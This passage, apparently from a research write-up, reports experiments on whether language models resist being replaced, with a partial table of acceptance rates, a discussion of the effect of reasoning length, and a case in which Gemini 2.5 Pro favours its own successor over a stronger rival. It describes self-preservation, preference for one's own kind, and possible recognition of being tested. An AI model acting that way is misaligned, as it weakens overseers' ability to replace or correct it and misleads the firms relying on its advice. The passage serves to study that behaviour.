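| The new system is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 67.9% | 16.7% |
| This is an evaluation | 78.7% | 19.7% |
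| Put the company's interests first | 48.3% | 27.4% |
| Accept replacement | 32.1% | 3.2% |

The models resisted replacement by a relative less than replacement by a competitor, even though the test scores were the same in both cases. Hao and Ho's models likewise preferred a copy to an equally capable stranger. An instrumental reasoner might favor a relative because it is more likely to share its goals, but a preference for one's own kind would have the same effect. The reasoning version's results varied by about 15 points between runs even without an added sentence, so only its largest changes are informative.

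Longer reasoning generally reduced the bias. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, it fell from 69.8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 37.9% at the highest. If the bias came from models working out that survival was useful, more reasoning should have strengthened it. The fall fits imitation or careless role-play better. It could also mean that models recognise the test when they reason for longer, and the evaluation row gives slight evidence of this for the reasoning version.

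Migliarini and colleagues also had models answer under their own names, using published test results. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by Gemini 3 Pro in 89% of trials and by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%, although Claude had the stronger results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted nearly every challenger in at least half of its trials, including some with weaker results than its own. Its low self-preservation rate may therefore reflect a tendency to defer to challengers, and a firm that followed its advice could end up with a worse system.
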